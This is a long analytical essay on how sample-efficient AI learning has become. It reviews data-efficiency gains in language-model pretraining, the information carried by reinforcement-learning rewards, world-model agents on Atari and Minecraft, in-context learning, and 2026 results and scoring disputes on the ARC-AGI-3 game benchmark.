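The experiment has other limits. Patel and Han tuned few settings carefully besides the learning rate, ran each cell of the 49-way grid only once, and left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts. The benchmark scores are noisy enough that the GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe at the largest budget. The Pile, a curated mixture that includes patents and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because training on ordinary web prose helps more on these benchmarks.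 Different choices of recipe, corpus or test could change the ratio considerably.

### Byrnes's accounting and the replies

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar view from the published record. He sorts progress into five kinds:

- changes to the core learning algorithm, such as network design and optimisers
- methods that make long inputs practical
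- engineering for particular hardware
- better data, including expert-written text and text generated by stronger models
- changes that don't reduce naturally to efficiency, such as reinforcement learning and the ability to handle images

Only the first kind concerns how well the learner learns. Byrnes includes the transformer and the Chinchilla correction in it, and estimates that its total contribution since 2018 is probably less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. The gains from hardware engineering are limited, because a chip can't do useful work more than 100% of the time. He suspects that they also get counted twice. When a company buys more chips, its utilisation might fall from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then bring it back to 60%, someone may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain as well as the growth in chips. He offers this as a partial explanation for why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's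 chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year.

As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open training program by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the match shows only that his account is possible. He also says he has no experience training language models.

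One commenter on the post objected that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested 15 techniques found in recent Chinese models, including an optimiser called Muon, which the commenter credits with a roughly twofold gain. Gundlach's group replied that their paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023, the period Ho and colleagues studied. Byrnes raised his estimate to a factor of ten after comments like this.

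The same commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher (2021) matches two openly documented model families from 2023 on a common-sense test, using about a tenth of the computation. Byrnes answered that better data could explain the difference, since Gopher's training data included 2.1 terabytes of books and the 2023 models' included about 0.1. That seems plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out better training methods.

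A stronger objection is that Gundlach and colleagues, like Patel and Han, ran small experiments, which would miss any improvements that help only large models. Another commenter argued that methods such as reinforcement learning do count as efficiency, since they let a small model match a larger one trained without them. That is right for benchmark scores, but those scores don't measure how much a model learns from each token in pretraining.

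### Spending computation on a fixed text

Other researchers have kept the training text fixed and studied how much more a model can learn from it. They do this because the computation spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%, according to estimates that Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*.

The models trained on 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words, which is less than a person hears and reads by adulthood. The obvious ways to use more computation are to repeat the text and to enlarge the model, but both soon stop helping. After too many passes, a model starts to memorise its training text, and its loss on new text rises. With the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

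Stronger regularisation fixed this, and loss then fell steadily as models grew. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay, which discourages memorisation by shrinking a network's weights a little at each training step.

Ensembles helped more. Kim and colleagues trained several models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text, then averaged their predictions. Three 300-million-parameter models together reached a lower loss than the researchers' fitted curve predicts for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the text.

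The headline 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. Among the models actually trained, the best single model was 2.09 times as data-efficient as the baseline, and an ensemble of five was 3.75 times as data-efficient. The baseline was fairly strong, since it already repeated the text up to eight times.

A public contest, NanoGPT Slowrun, has gone further. Entrants train on 100 million tokens with practically no limit on computation. According to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), by March an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched the performance a standard recipe would need a billion tokens to reach, a tenfold gain in sample efficiency within weeks of the contest's start.

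In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues raised the gain in sample efficiency to 12.9-fold (*q0*, 2026). They repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate within one training run instead of training every member of the ensemble from scratch. The model settles each time the rate falls, and they save a copy before raising the rate again to move the model towards a different solution. Later copies also learn to match the full set of probabilities that the previous copy assigned to possible next tokens, which carries more information than the single correct token. They use a small held-out text to set how much weight each copy gets in the combined prediction.

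| Recipe | Unique tokens | Data efficiency over that experiment's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model, strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 2.09× |
| Ensemble of five such models (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 3.75× |
| Eight 1.8-billion-parameter models, 256 epochs in total (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million | about 10× |
| Saved copies from two runs, 256 epochs in total (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million | about 12× |
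| Saved copies, 960 epochs in total (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million | about 12.9× |

The two groups used different baselines, so the upper rows can't be compared directly with the lower ones. Mandal and colleagues also report a 16-fold gain measured by accuracy on three benchmarks. But their scaled-up system averaged 66.0% and their ordinary ensemble 64.4%, on tests with standard errors of about one percentage point each, so the exact multiplier is unreliable.

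These gains in sample efficiency are real, but they require a lot of computation. The models make 960 passes over 100 million tokens, so they process 96 billion tokens in total. The baseline recipe would need 1.29 billion unique tokens to do as well, and a single pass over those would take 1/74 as much processing. If developers' computation grew fourfold a year, they would have 74 times as much in about three years, though they would have other uses for it.

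Time may be a tighter limit. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which covers corpora of 333 million to 3 billion tokens, found that the best result with unlimited computation can require an impractical number of consecutive training steps. Adding chips doesn't let these steps run at the same time, because each one starts from the result of the one before. Ensembles avoid part of the problem because their members can train in parallel. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) has begun to fit scaling laws that include the number of members.

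### Synthetic text

Text written by a model could also stretch a fixed corpus, but it saves real data only if the model that wrote it was trained on the same limited corpus. If a large model trained on trillions of tokens writes textbooks for a small one, the small model's apparent efficiency comes partly from the large model's training data.

Kim and colleagues ran a test that meets this condition. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on their 200 million tokens, had it generate new text without any prompt, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the real and generated text together. The second model clearly outperformed the first and matched the loss that their curve predicts for an infinitely large single model trained on the real text alone. This is surprising because the generated text contains no new information about the world, and earlier work had found that models trained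 on their own output tend to degrade. Mixing in the real text seems to prevent that. They also trained one small model to learn from an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement, so the extra computation need not continue after training.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining takes the idea further. A model first learns from its corpus how related documents differ, then writes new documents related to those in the corpus. A new model then trains on both the original and the new documents.

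Some researchers have tried training models on synthetic data that contains no language before ordinary pretraining. One version uses cellular automata, which are grids where each cell changes at every step according to its neighbours' values. A small random neural network supplies the rule, and the model learns to predict how the grid will develop. Researchers hope this teaches the model general habits, such as inferring a hidden rule or tracking something over a long stretch, that later help with language. Lee and colleagues reported in 2026 that 164 million tokens of this data reduced the perplexity of a 1.6-billion-parameter model by 5.7%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that a model is choosing between.

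Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (*Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, 2026) reproduced most of this gain, at 5.4%. They then gave the network smaller random starting values for its token representations. The models with and without the warm-up both improved, but the one without it improved more, which closed the gap. Much of the apparent benefit had therefore come from poor starting values in the comparison model.

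The warm-up gave a smaller benefit when it was added on top of ordinary training. With the best starting values for each method, it helped at 50 million and 100 million tokens of real text, about the amount a child hears, but not at 1 billion. When the warm-up and real text shared a fixed computing budget, the warm-up never gave a lower loss. Even with only 100 million real tokens available, repeating them worked better than every kind of synthetic warm-up that Stern and colleagues tried. The models also forgot the synthetic task when they were then trained on language. Mixing in synthetic data throughout training prevented this but did not make the models significantly better at language.

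### What rate the evidence supports

Savings in computation can be roughly converted into savings in tokens. If developers keep model size and data in the same proportion, computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a k-fold saving in computation is a √k-fold saving in tokens. Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain from better recipes then becomes a 1.9-fold saving in tokens over six years, or about 11% a year. Byrnes's ceiling of 30% a year becomes about 14%. At those rates, sample efficiency doubles every five or six years, while the popular figure for compute efficiency is a doubling every eight months.

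That conversion assumes that old and new recipes have the same ideal ratio of tokens to parameters, and it relies on small-scale experiments. It also leaves out the switch to transformers, which may have improved sample efficiency by an amount nobody has measured separately. A rate of 10 to 15% a year is the best available estimate for small models on fixed text, but the rate at the frontier could be higher.

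It also describes a period when few people were trying to save data. Text was plentiful and computation was the constraint, so researchers kept the changes that saved computation. The Slowrun results suggest that anyone willing to use more computation could have cut data needs by a factor of ten, mostly through regularisation and ensembling, which are decades old. The results don't establish a yearly rate of improvement. The rise from 10-fold in March to 12.9-fold in June came partly from nearly quadrupling the number of epochs. With the same number of epochs, efficiency rose only to about 12-fold.

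No one has shown that the factor holds at the scale of leading models, either. Kim and colleagues fitted curves that predict a roughly constant multiplier as the corpus grows, but they tested at most 1.6 billion tokens, and leading models train on around ten thousand times more. If a 13-fold saving held at that scale, a model that now trains on 15 to 40 trillion tokens would need between 1 and 3 trillion, which is still thousands of times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

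## What reinforcement learning gets from each trial

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks usually gives a model one score at the end of a rollout, which may be thousands or millions of tokens long, whereas pretraining gives it a training signal at every token. That one score carries very little information, yet this kind of reinforcement learning produced much of the recent improvement in models' mathematics and programming.

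### Scoring a group of attempts

A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several separate answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 64.
2. A scorer gives each answer a reward. In the simplest version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, a program checks the final answer and awards 1 or 0.
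3. The training software works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group. This is the answer's advantage.
4. An update to the weights makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and the tokens in below-average answers less likely.

If the rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

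GRPO also limits how far each update can go. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. Training maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. With ε = 0.2, making a token in a successful answer more than 20% likelier than before brings no further gain.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when a correct answer includes a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. Only comparison across many attempts averages this out. GRPO's predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected score at each token. GRPO avoids the need for this network by using the group's average score instead, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it often needs far more samples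 per question than PPO.

### Why a pass or fail is worth at most one bit

A pass-or-fail score answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries a full bit only when both results are equally likely. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in the score is

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

A pass-or-fail score provides an average of 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. The amount falls in the same way as the pass rate approaches 100%. At exactly 0%, the score provides no information because the result was certain.

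The GRPO formula leads to the same conclusion because if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards give the update no direction. Larger groups help only if the model occasionally succeeds. A group of 64 has a 6% chance of containing a success if the model succeeds once per 1,000 attempts, but only about a 1 in 1,600 chance if it succeeds once per 100,000.

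Developers can get around this by choosing tasks that the model solves about half the time, or by giving partial credit. *DeepSeekMath* also describes scoring each step of the reasoning. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) keeps only samples with a non-zero advantage and updates the model only once it has a full batch of them. This avoids empty updates, but generating the discarded samples still takes computation.

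### Ord's argument that this training scales badly

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a token provides at most 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits later, when the context makes most tokens predictable. A reasoning rollout of more than 10,000 tokens provides at most one bit, or under 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses that an attempt may reach a million tokens. Overall, he estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

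*LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, supports the low estimate of the information in each trial. The company froze a model's weights and trained only a small add-on, called an adapter. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. The scores supplied at most one bit per attempt, or 320,000 bits (40 kilobytes) in total. Training the smallest adapter, with 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model, though small adapters ran out of capacity in supervised training on large datasets. At one bit per attempt, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, over 5.3 million attempts.

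Ord's second piece of evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses them to estimate how extra computation affected the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 shows a similar slope.

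Ord then combines this with older estimates that 1,000 times more thinking is worth about as much as 100 times more training, and concludes that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. That was affordable while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training budget, but xAI's charts suggested that the company had already spent as much on it for Grok 4 as on pretraining. Ord expected perhaps one or two more cheap jumps beyond GPT-5.

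If reinforcement learning got a constant 10,000 times less information per operation, its curve would move sideways on a logarithmic plot but keep the same slope. Ord accepted this when a reader pointed it out. A constant information gap therefore doesn't explain the flatter slope, but longer rollouts as training proceeds can explain part of it. DeepSeek-R1's answers lengthened from about 500 to 9,000 tokens, roughly in line with the number of training steps. If computation per step grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, total computation grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more computation allows only 10 times more steps.

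*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, also questions the 10,000-fold figure. The figure rests on a few points from charts that mostly had no numbers on the horizontal axis, and OpenAI had little reason to make this training efficient while it was cheap. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at a much smaller scale. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's requirement from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, so his forecast is very sensitive to the slope, which outsiders can't measure well.

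### Few bits, well aimed

Counting bits also ignores how relevant they are to the task, as Ord acknowledges. Much of what a model learns from predicting a web page is irrelevant to whether it can fix a program, while a test result is directly relevant. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) bases a reply on this point. Its main evidence is that reinforcement learning works better in practice than ordinary supervised training on the model's own successful answers, even though the supervised training gives a signal at every token and should win easily if the number of bits were what mattered.

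The essay, which describes itself as speculative, calls reinforcement learning on language models "vastly more sample efficient than pretraining" because large gains can appear within ten training steps. That claim depends on counting steps rather than attempts, and R1-Zero generated 512 answers at every step, so ten steps would be 5,120 attempts. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can improve by training on a single problem, though it attempts that problem many times.

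In the essay's account, reinforcement learning works on language models because pretraining has already taught them most of what they need. A few thousand well-aimed bits can make a model reliably use a skill it already shows occasionally, but they can't teach it a language from scratch. Ord's best guess is instead that reinforcement learning is good at teaching a narrow task in great depth but will lack breadth, so that models improve greatly on the tasks developers choose and less on everything else.

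Denser feedback helps when it is relevant. Thinking Machines Lab reported a 50- to 100-fold speed-up over outcome-only training when a stronger model grades every token of the learner's own attempts. Because this method requires a stronger model, it transfers an existing skill more efficiently but doesn't show how to learn a new one from few trials.

### Practising inside a world model

A trial shows much more than its result. A failed program leaves an error message, and a lost game shows how the opponents move. An agent that learns to predict these observations gets information from every step, even if it never scores. It can then use the resulting world model to try out actions without taking them in the real environment.

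*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the strongest agents of this kind. One network compresses each screen into a short list of numbers, and another predicts how an action will change that list and what reward will follow. A third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates future reward. Before each move in an Atari game, the agent samples up to eight candidate actions and examines 16 imagined positions, giving more of them to the actions that look best. It then trains its networks to match the result of that search. It also reanalyzes old experience with its latest model, so much later in training it can still learn something new from a move made in the first minutes of play.

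The usual test of sample efficiency is Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 video games, or about two hours of play per game. A score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches a human reference player. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) traces the reference scores to a professional player, and *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) says the player had the same amount of practice as the agents.

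EfficientZero V2 reached a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, beating the professional on both averages. The mean overstates its typical performance because Breakout and Demon Attack, where it scored more than 12 times the human level, account for about two-fifths of the total. The professional still won 11 of the 26 games: Alien, Amidar, Battle Zone, Chopper Command, Freeway, Frostbite, Hero, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye and Seaquest.

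The agent lost some of those games by huge margins. In Private Eye, a detective game, it scored 100 and the person scored 69,571. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the agent never scored. Rewards in such games can come only after a long series of right moves, so an agent that starts with no knowledge may never find one to learn from, while a person already knows what a road is. The benchmark is also relatively easy for machines. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) notes that its 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory. With unlimited play, an agent called Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the full Atari set, including some known to be very hard, by rewarding itself for finding new situations. Slow learners can therefore master those games, but they need more than two hours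 of play.

The Dreamer agents practise long imagined sequences instead of searching before each move. DreamerV3 (2023) was the first to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), collected them without playing the game during training. It learned a simulator from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, practised inside the simulator, and then obtained diamonds in the real game. It outperformed earlier agents that had used 100 times more data. Even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' key presses and mouse movements, the simulator kept most of its ability to predict what an action would do.

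### How fast Atari agents have improved

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that the first EfficientZero matched the typical performance of DQN, the agent that made deep reinforcement learning famous, with 500 times less play.

| Agent | Year | Frames of play per game | World model | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 200 million | No | 0.96 | 2.20 |
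| SimPLe | 2019 | 400,000 | Yes | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| SPR | 2020 | 400,000 | No | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 400,000 | Yes | 1.16 | 1.90 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 400,000 | Yes | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| BBF | 2023 | 400,000 | No | 0.92 | 2.25 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 400,000 | Yes | 1.29 | 2.43 |

A 500-fold saving in under seven years means that sample efficiency doubled about every nine months, far faster than the 10 to 15% a year estimated above for pretraining on fixed text. But DQN is an easy baseline to beat, because its designers weren't trying to save data. It updated its network once every four actions, while BBF works best with eight updates per action, or 32 times as many. Part of the trend therefore comes from using more computation on each sample, as in the pretraining experiments.

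Progress on this benchmark has been slower since 2021. EfficientZero beat the human player in 14 games, and its successor did so in 15. More recently, Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five copies of BBF and raised its score from 0.84 to 0.96, using about eight times the computation. (They averaged the middle half of all results and used a version of BBF that needs less computation, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.) Making BBF's network five times wider lowered the score to 0.72. *Mixture-of-World Models* used a single model for all 26 games, with half the storage of an older method. It scored 1.10, slightly below the 1.14 its authors got from that method.

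Scores at a fixed two hours can't be converted into a yearly reduction in the data needed, so the rate since 2021 is unknown. Extrapolating the nine-month doubling would be risky, and applying it to language models, which train differently, would be riskier still.

### Whether imagined practice counts

EfficientZero V2's published settings allow a rough estimate of how much imagined play it uses. It makes about one training update per action, each update revisits 256 old positions, and each position gets a 16-step search. That comes to about 400 million imagined positions per game, which would take over 300 days to play at the game's normal speed, compared with two hours of real play.

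Steven Byrnes, who gave the AlphaZero example, thinks such figures belong in any comparison with people. He adds that people who rehearse something in their heads mostly stop attending to their surroundings. Mental practice therefore uses up some of a person's waking hours, whereas a computer can do as much of it as its owner will pay for. One reader suggested that the brain might run fast simulations below awareness, which would mean the human total is also far larger than it looks. Byrnes finds this implausible, and no measurement settles the question.

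EfficientZero V2 is sample-efficient where real trials are scarce, as with a robot that breaks when it falls. Its success is weaker evidence that machines now learn as people do. Dreamer 4 needs more careful interpretation, because "no interaction with the game" leaves out the 2,500 hours of recorded play by other people that were used to build its simulator. In a field without such recordings, the simulator could not be built this way.

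### What has carried over to language models

Little of this has reached frontier language models. GRPO dropped the value network that Atari agents depend on. *DeepSeekMath* explains that a value network is hard to train for text because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. Replay has also worked poorly for language models. Atari agents learn well from old experience, but language-model training can become unstable if the answers come from even a slightly outdated copy of the model. DeepSeek made a single update after each round of answers and then generated new ones.

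*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* suggests that old experience is less useful for training a pretrained model than an untrained network, because it gives a slightly wrong signal. Almost any signal improves an untrained network, but a pretrained model is already finely adjusted, so a slightly wrong signal is likely to make it worse. If that's right, some of the tricks that made Atari agents efficient may not work for large models without changes.

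Learned world models are missing for a more practical reason. Running code takes little compute and shows exactly what the code does, so there is little point in training a model to predict the result. Driving is different, and both Waymo and Tesla now train their software in learned simulators. By mid-2026, nobody had demonstrated a world model of comparable breadth for general language-model agents. Such a model would be most useful where real trials are slow or expensive, as in laboratory work or training another large model.

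## Learning within a task from context and exploration

Learning in context does not change a model's weights, unlike pretraining and reinforcement learning. Between March and September 2026, the best models went from failing almost completely on one prominent test of this ability to beating the typical successful human player.

### How a model learns with fixed weights

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called an activation, and revises that list layer by layer. The activations depend on the input while the weights stay fixed, so new material in the input can change what the model does, but the model loses whatever it learned from that material once it is removed.

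Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. At each position, the model computes a query q, which represents what information would be useful there. Each position it can look back at supplies a key kᵢ, which represents what that position contains, and a value vᵢ, which is the information it passes on. Leaving out a scaling constant, the result is a weighted average of the values:

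output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

The better a key matches the query, the more weight attention gives its value. Training sets the rules for computing queries, keys and values, but their contents come from the input. A model can therefore find an earlier example in the input that resembles the present case and reuse what followed it, even if neither the example nor the case appeared in training.

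Attention can also do something closer to ordinary training. Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the task is to predict y for a new x using a linear rule, y = w·x. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, adjusts w in small steps that reduce the error. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η on the squared error gives

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ,

so the prediction for the new x is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). Now take a simplified attention layer without the exponential, and let the keys be xᵢ, the values yᵢ and the query x. Its output is Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), which is the same prediction up to the constant η. The layer has done a step of training inside its activations. Von Oswald and colleagues described this equivalence in 2023 and found that small transformers trained on such problems behaved much as it predicts. Commercial language models use the full formula, many layers and ordinary text,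 so the result shows what attention is able to do, and leaves open how much of it happens in a large model.

Another account, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021, treats learning in context as Bayesian inference. Pretraining gives the model a prior over the rules that might be at work in a piece of text, and each example shifts probability towards the rules that fit:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

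Suppose the right rule starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and fits every example, while each wrong rule has an even chance of fitting any one example. The right rule's probability rises to about 51% after 10 examples and 97% after 15. If it had started at 1 in a million, reaching those probabilities would take 20 and 25 examples.

In this toy case, a model whose prior gives the correct rule a thousandth of the probability needs only ten extra examples. Learning also levels off quickly, because once one rule has nearly all the probability, further examples change little. But a model can't learn a rule that its prior excludes, however many examples it sees. A model with a strong prior for the wrong rule can also need many examples to abandon it, which happened often in the game tests described below.

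### Using an explanation and finding one

Models can already make good use of material that someone supplies, as Gou and colleagues showed in their software-engineering experiment, but working out the same material themselves is harder. *ARC-AGI Arcade*, a blog post by the software vendor Agno, compares the two on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 without notes and 96.42 with notes from GPT-5.6, a stronger model. With the notes, it also wrote 65,000 tokens per game instead of 195,000.

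This is one vendor's result, and good notes on a game can contain most of the solution. Still, the small model was evidently far better at following a correct account of a game than at discovering one. A benchmark that tests a model on a manual it has been given measures only the easier half of the problem, so the games without instructions are a better test of how much experience a model needs.

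### From grid puzzles to games

The earlier ARC puzzles present all the evidence at once, as a few pairs of coloured grids. In the first public contest, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger did little by itself to improve scores. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the breakthrough for language models came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering.

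The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for the first version. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025*. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

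The ARC Prize Foundation believes that practice on similar puzzles produced some of this progress. A developer can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The resulting model has trained on something close to almost every possible test puzzle, so it has little left to learn during the test. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the number 3 with green and 6 with magenta. ARC puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, but not that Google had set out to train it for the test.

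In ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, players aren't told the rules or the goal and must gather the evidence themselves. They see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation has made 25 of the 135 games public, uses 55 to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for its competition.

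The designers tried to limit how much prior knowledge could help. The games draw on a basic sense of objects, geometry, physics and purposeful agents, and avoid letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys or flowers. The designers considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

### Scoring by actions

Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so reasoning and tool calls are free. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI needs a, the level score is

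S = (h/a)².

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. At 20 actions it would score 25%. Squaring penalizes trial and error heavily, but it also exaggerates improvement. An AI that takes three times as many actions as the baseline scores 11%, so a rise from 11% to 100% is a threefold gain in action efficiency.

Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level has 1/21 of the weight and the last has 6/21. A system can score up to 115% on a level, so a high score on one level can make up for a low score on another, but the total for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

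To save money, testers stop an agent once it has used five times the human median for a level, so in practice any level it finishes earns at least 4%. A very low total therefore means that the system finished almost no levels. If every game had six levels, a model could score 0.5% over 55 games by matching human efficiency on the easy first level of six games and finishing nothing else.

### How people played

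ARC Prize Foundation recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions in San Francisco and did not require puzzle-solving skill. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. The figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that people completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the public games. All ten people who tried one of these games finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

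The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. This gave luck too much influence, since in at least one level an uninformed early choice could rule out the shortest solution. ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%. The two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point. They were in place by 20 April, so they can't explain the much larger rises that followed.

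The median covers only people who completed the level, so on later levels a model is compared with the more able players. An AI that scores 100% has therefore done much better than the average person who played.

### The scores in 2026

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5%, and no other frontier model scored above 0.4%. The table shows the main results since then on the 55 games used for commercial models. Its figures come from several ARC Prize pages and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the competition results of 4 December.

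| Date | Model | Standard harness | Highest score ARC Prize lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

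A harness is the software that shows the model each frame, carries out its moves and controls what stays in the model's input. The standard harness is the same for every company's model. It keeps any notes the model writes but discards the private reasoning behind each move.

OpenAI objected to this in July. Its engineers noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for about 42 frames of 4,096 cells each. People take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game.

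OpenAI then ran the model with two settings from its own products, one that kept its private reasoning between moves and one that summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. The weights were the same in both runs, so much of the apparent inability to learn came from the harness discarding the model's earlier reasoning and other old material.

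François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the benchmark. ARC Prize now reports a second score from its Provider Adapter, which uses each company's own features for managing context.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which much of the press coverage compared, came from different setups. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. When each model kept its reasoning, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra scored 99.9%, but this understates the gain because Sol's score comes from the easier public games.

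The earliest scores are less comparable with later ones. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organization reworded the prompt after Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, inviting models to carry notes forward, but did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost, about $40,000. The March models might have scored slightly higher with the new wording.

### How Astra learns a game

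For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff used coding agents to review 160 replays and checked the findings by hand. The most common failure among these early 2026 models was to identify what a key did without working out how the game as a whole worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two actions to reproduce the pattern on the screen.

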